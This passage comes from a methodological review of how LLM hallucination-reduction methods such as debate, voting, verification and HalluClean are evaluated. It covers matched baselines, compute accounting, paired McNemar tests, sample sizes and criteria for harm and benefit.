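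The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. On school maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% with a single line of reasoning, 86.7% when three copies debated, and 89.0% with a vote over several answers that used as many tokens as the debate. Debate scored higher than the single line of reasoning but lower than the vote, although the difference between debate and vote was small enough to be due to chance. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.7% both with a single line of reasoning and after three rounds of criticising and rewriting its answer. It scored 92.3% with a vote that used as many tokens as the rewriting.

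Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing among the same eight answers. For the two smaller models, taking the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher than asking the model to pick the best one. The difference for the 7-billion-parameter model was 2 points or less and could have been due to chance.

The strength of the checker can change whether checking beats voting. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model write four answers to each maths or science problem, then tested different ways of choosing among them. The checking prompt told the checker to quote the facts that each solution relied on and test its conditions. Checking did 2.2 to 3.3 points worse than a vote when the model that wrote the answers also checked them, but 3.5 to 5.9 points better than a vote when a stronger model used the same prompt.

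The stronger model did 0.6 to 9.2 points better still when it could reason freely instead of following the structured form. Its extra ability therefore explains the gain, and the structure did not help. If Agrawal and colleagues had tested only the stronger model with the structured prompt, they could easily have credited the structure with the gain.

Debate has been tested in this way most often. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used 23 open-weight models to compare debates among three copies over three rounds with nine independent answers. The table gives average scores in per cent.

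| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies, share of checkable claims supported | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single answer on all four tasks, by up to 6.6 points, but did not clearly beat the nine answers on any of them. The biography result is the closest to a direct measure of hallucination, but it pools nine separate biographies, and the pooling method may account for part of the margin.

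Other results are more favourable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate slightly beat voting on average when both had the same upper limit on computation. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds inferred unstated product attributes better than a majority vote of ten answers. Exchanging answers may help models more with interpretation than with recalling facts.

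Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to everyday fact-checking in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. They gave every method the same 300 real claims with the same passages, some of them irrelevant. Each method had to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted, disputed by conflicting evidence or impossible to settle. A 9-billion-parameter model classified 186 claims correctly when asked once, and 196 by majority vote when asked five times with the passages in different orders.

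In the staged procedure, two roles proposed quotations for and against the claim, a third judged what each quotation established, and a program derived the verdict. It used about as many tokens as the vote but was right on only 164 claims, with abstentions counted as "impossible to settle". Of the verdicts it did reach, 78% were right, compared with 75% for the single call. It did worse overall because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single call had got right. Using the staged verdict where there was one and the single call's verdict elsewhere gave 195 correct verdicts, almost exactly as many as the vote.

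Methods that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation. The debates in Ferreira and colleagues' test generated about as much text as the nine answers but processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each copy reread the others' answers. A good report would therefore give the number of calls, the tokens generated and the tokens read. It would also give the number of answers in the vote. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), the average accuracy of voting rose from three answers to six and again from six to nine for all three models tested, so comparing a nine-call debate with a three-answer vote would have favored the debate.

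*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate among models with having each model revise its answers alone. It also included a control in which models read explanations written for unrelated problems, which helps separate the effect of useful criticism from the effect of having more text to read. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was no more accurate.

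A tester should also check that the stages ran as intended. Mirzaei included Reflexion, which has a model retry only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, some debates exceeded the models' input limits and ended in empty answers, which counted as errors. In the comparison that matched sampling settings, debate scored 1.8 points below voting before they fixed this and less than 0.1 points below afterwards.

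### Evidence, length and wording

When a procedure both restructures the reasoning and adds documents, the cleanest design tests each change alone, both together, and neither. Zhao and Zhang did this with HalluClean, their plan-and-check procedure, on HaluEval's question-answering texts. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 correctly classified as hallucinated or sound.

| | Without background text | With background text |
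|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| HalluClean | 66.5 | 82.3 |

HalluClean with the text scored 23 points higher than a direct question without it. Comparing only these two setups would make the whole gain look like an effect of the procedure, but the procedure alone added about 7 points and the text alone added 6. Together they added more than the sum, probably because the extra steps are more useful when the model has something to check against.

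Two models with the same tool may also use it differently. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a correction procedure with a tool that checks whether web links work. After correction, 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's answers were dead, compared with 7.5% in preliminary tests with GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed. A record of each tool call and what the model did next would show this difference.

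Length matters most in answers that contain many claims. Chain-of-Verification halved the number of unsupported facts in biographies but also made the biographies about a quarter shorter. Deleting a quarter of the original facts at random would have removed about a quarter of the unsupported ones, so shortening alone could account for half of the reduction. A harder test would remove the facts the model was least sure of, as the coverage control does with the least confident answers.

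Wording can have a larger effect than the stages. Most of HalluClean's improvement on contradictions came from its short description of the task, so a fair baseline would include that description. Wording can also hide a benefit. When Ferreira and colleagues gave debating models three nearly identical personas, accuracy on knowledge and school maths questions fell by 4 to 7 points compared with the same debate without personas.

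### The paired test

Even a well-matched comparison can produce a difference by chance. When two methods answer the same items, those that both get right or both get wrong don't show which method is better, so McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one method gets right. If the methods were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either method.

Zhao and Zhang used this test to compare HalluClean with a direct question on 400 question-answering texts. HalluClean was right and the direct question wrong on 112 of them, and the reverse was true on 83. The test statistic, with a small correction for using whole numbers, is

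(|gained − lost| − 1)² / (gained + lost) = (29 − 1)² / 195 = 4.02

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here p = 0.045, so two equally accurate methods would show a gap at least this large about 4.5% of the time. On dialogue, HalluClean gained 84 items and lost 71, which gives a statistic of 0.93 and p = 0.335, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Calculating this statistic requires the numbers of items gained and lost, not just the net gain. On question answering, HalluClean had a net gain of 29 correct items, or about 7 points of accuracy. If it had gained 32 items and lost only 3, the net gain would have been the same, but the statistic would have been 22.4, which is much stronger evidence.

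The question-answering result is also weaker than it looks, because Zhao and Zhang tested five tasks, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The Holm correction, a standard adjustment that Mirzaei applied, raises the p-value for question answering to 0.09, while the results for summaries, maths and contradictions remain significant. Even a significant result does not show that the structure was responsible, because HalluClean used three calls to reach its verdict and the direct question used one, and a paired test cannot remove that confound.

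The number of items a test needs depends on how small an effect the tester wants to find and how many items change between right and wrong. For a test at the 5% level that finds a real effect four times out of five, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

2.8 × √(share of items that change / number of items)

This formula reproduces the limits that Pavlíček and colleagues give for their 300 claims. When 8% of the verdicts changed, they could detect a difference of 4.6 points, and when 22% changed, 7.6 points. Rearranging it gives the approximate number of items needed:

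| Share of items that change | 5-point difference | 2-point difference | 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 630 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 39,200 |

In HalluClean's dialogue test, 39% of the 400 items changed, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points. The observed difference was about 3 points, which would take roughly 2,900 items to detect reliably. The nonsignificant result is therefore poor evidence that HalluClean has no effect on dialogue.

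Results on some items would change even if the tester ran the same method twice. Pavlíček and colleagues found that voting over reordered passages, with no other change in procedure, altered whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims. Repeating the baseline shows how much of the change is noise. It also helps to run the paired test once on whether each answer is wrong and once on whether it is correct, because an abstention is neither.

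### Criteria for harm and benefit

Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources for evidence that reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. Their criterion for harm concerns one specified change, such as turning on a thinking mode or changing a training reward. Let ΔR be the resulting change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better for both. The change does harm in their sense if

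ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

where δR and δF are the smallest gain and loss that matter, which the researcher chooses in advance. Both methods must face the same items and the same judge. A test of a thinking mode has to use one set of weights and keep its other settings fixed, while a test of training has to start from one base model and control the rest of the training.

The whole plausible range for each effect also has to lie beyond its margin. Suppose the margins are 1 point each, and a change raises maths accuracy by an estimated 6 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 8. It lowers factual accuracy by an estimated 3 points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 7 to a gain of 1. The best estimates meet the criterion, but the study has not shown that the change harms factual accuracy, because the true effect might be zero.

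None of the 58 sources met the criterion. Yu and colleagues took 34 from their survey's collection and found the other 24 through further searches. Dropping the requirements for margins and reported uncertainty made no difference, so strict statistics were not the main obstacle. Yao and colleagues' comparison of 12 model pairs failed because data, rewards and training methods varied together. The comparison of Qwen3's two modes lacked a separate measure of reasoning ability and also changed the prompts and sampling settings. Tests of longer reasoning measured the number of tokens rather than ability, and the models' willingness to answer affected the results.

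This does not show that reasoning is safe or beneficial. A study that never measured reasoning separately could not have met the criterion for harm, however much harm occurred. A change would also not meet it if it made a model worse at both reasoning and facts, or better at both. Yu and colleagues describe their result as a finding about how researchers design and report studies.

Benefit needs its own criterion, which mirrors theirs: fewer hallucinations with no loss of correct answers. If ΔW is the change in the share of questions answered wrongly and ΔC the change in the share answered correctly, a procedure helps if

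ΔW < −δW and ΔC > −δC

Here δW is the smallest reduction worth having. No test of finite size can prove that a loss is exactly zero, so δC is a small loss that the tester decides in advance to ignore. At equal coverage, the two parts of the criterion amount to the same thing, because every wrong answer removed must become a correct one.

Şenol's procedure does not meet this criterion, since it lost about 8 correct answers per 100 questions while avoiding 4 wrong ones. VeriFY, which Altinisik and colleagues used to train models to check themselves, comes closer. With Gemma-2-9B, it meets the criterion if the tester accepts losing 2.3 correct answers per 100 questions. Altinisik and colleagues plot correct answers against wrong ones for every method, which makes this tradeoff easy to see. A method that fails the criterion may still be useful where errors do serious harm, though a simple confidence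 threshold might achieve the same tradeoff.

The criterion can be met. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Those models were trained separately, so GPT-5's results on SimpleQA are more relevant to reasoning. GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones at low reasoning effort than at minimal effort.
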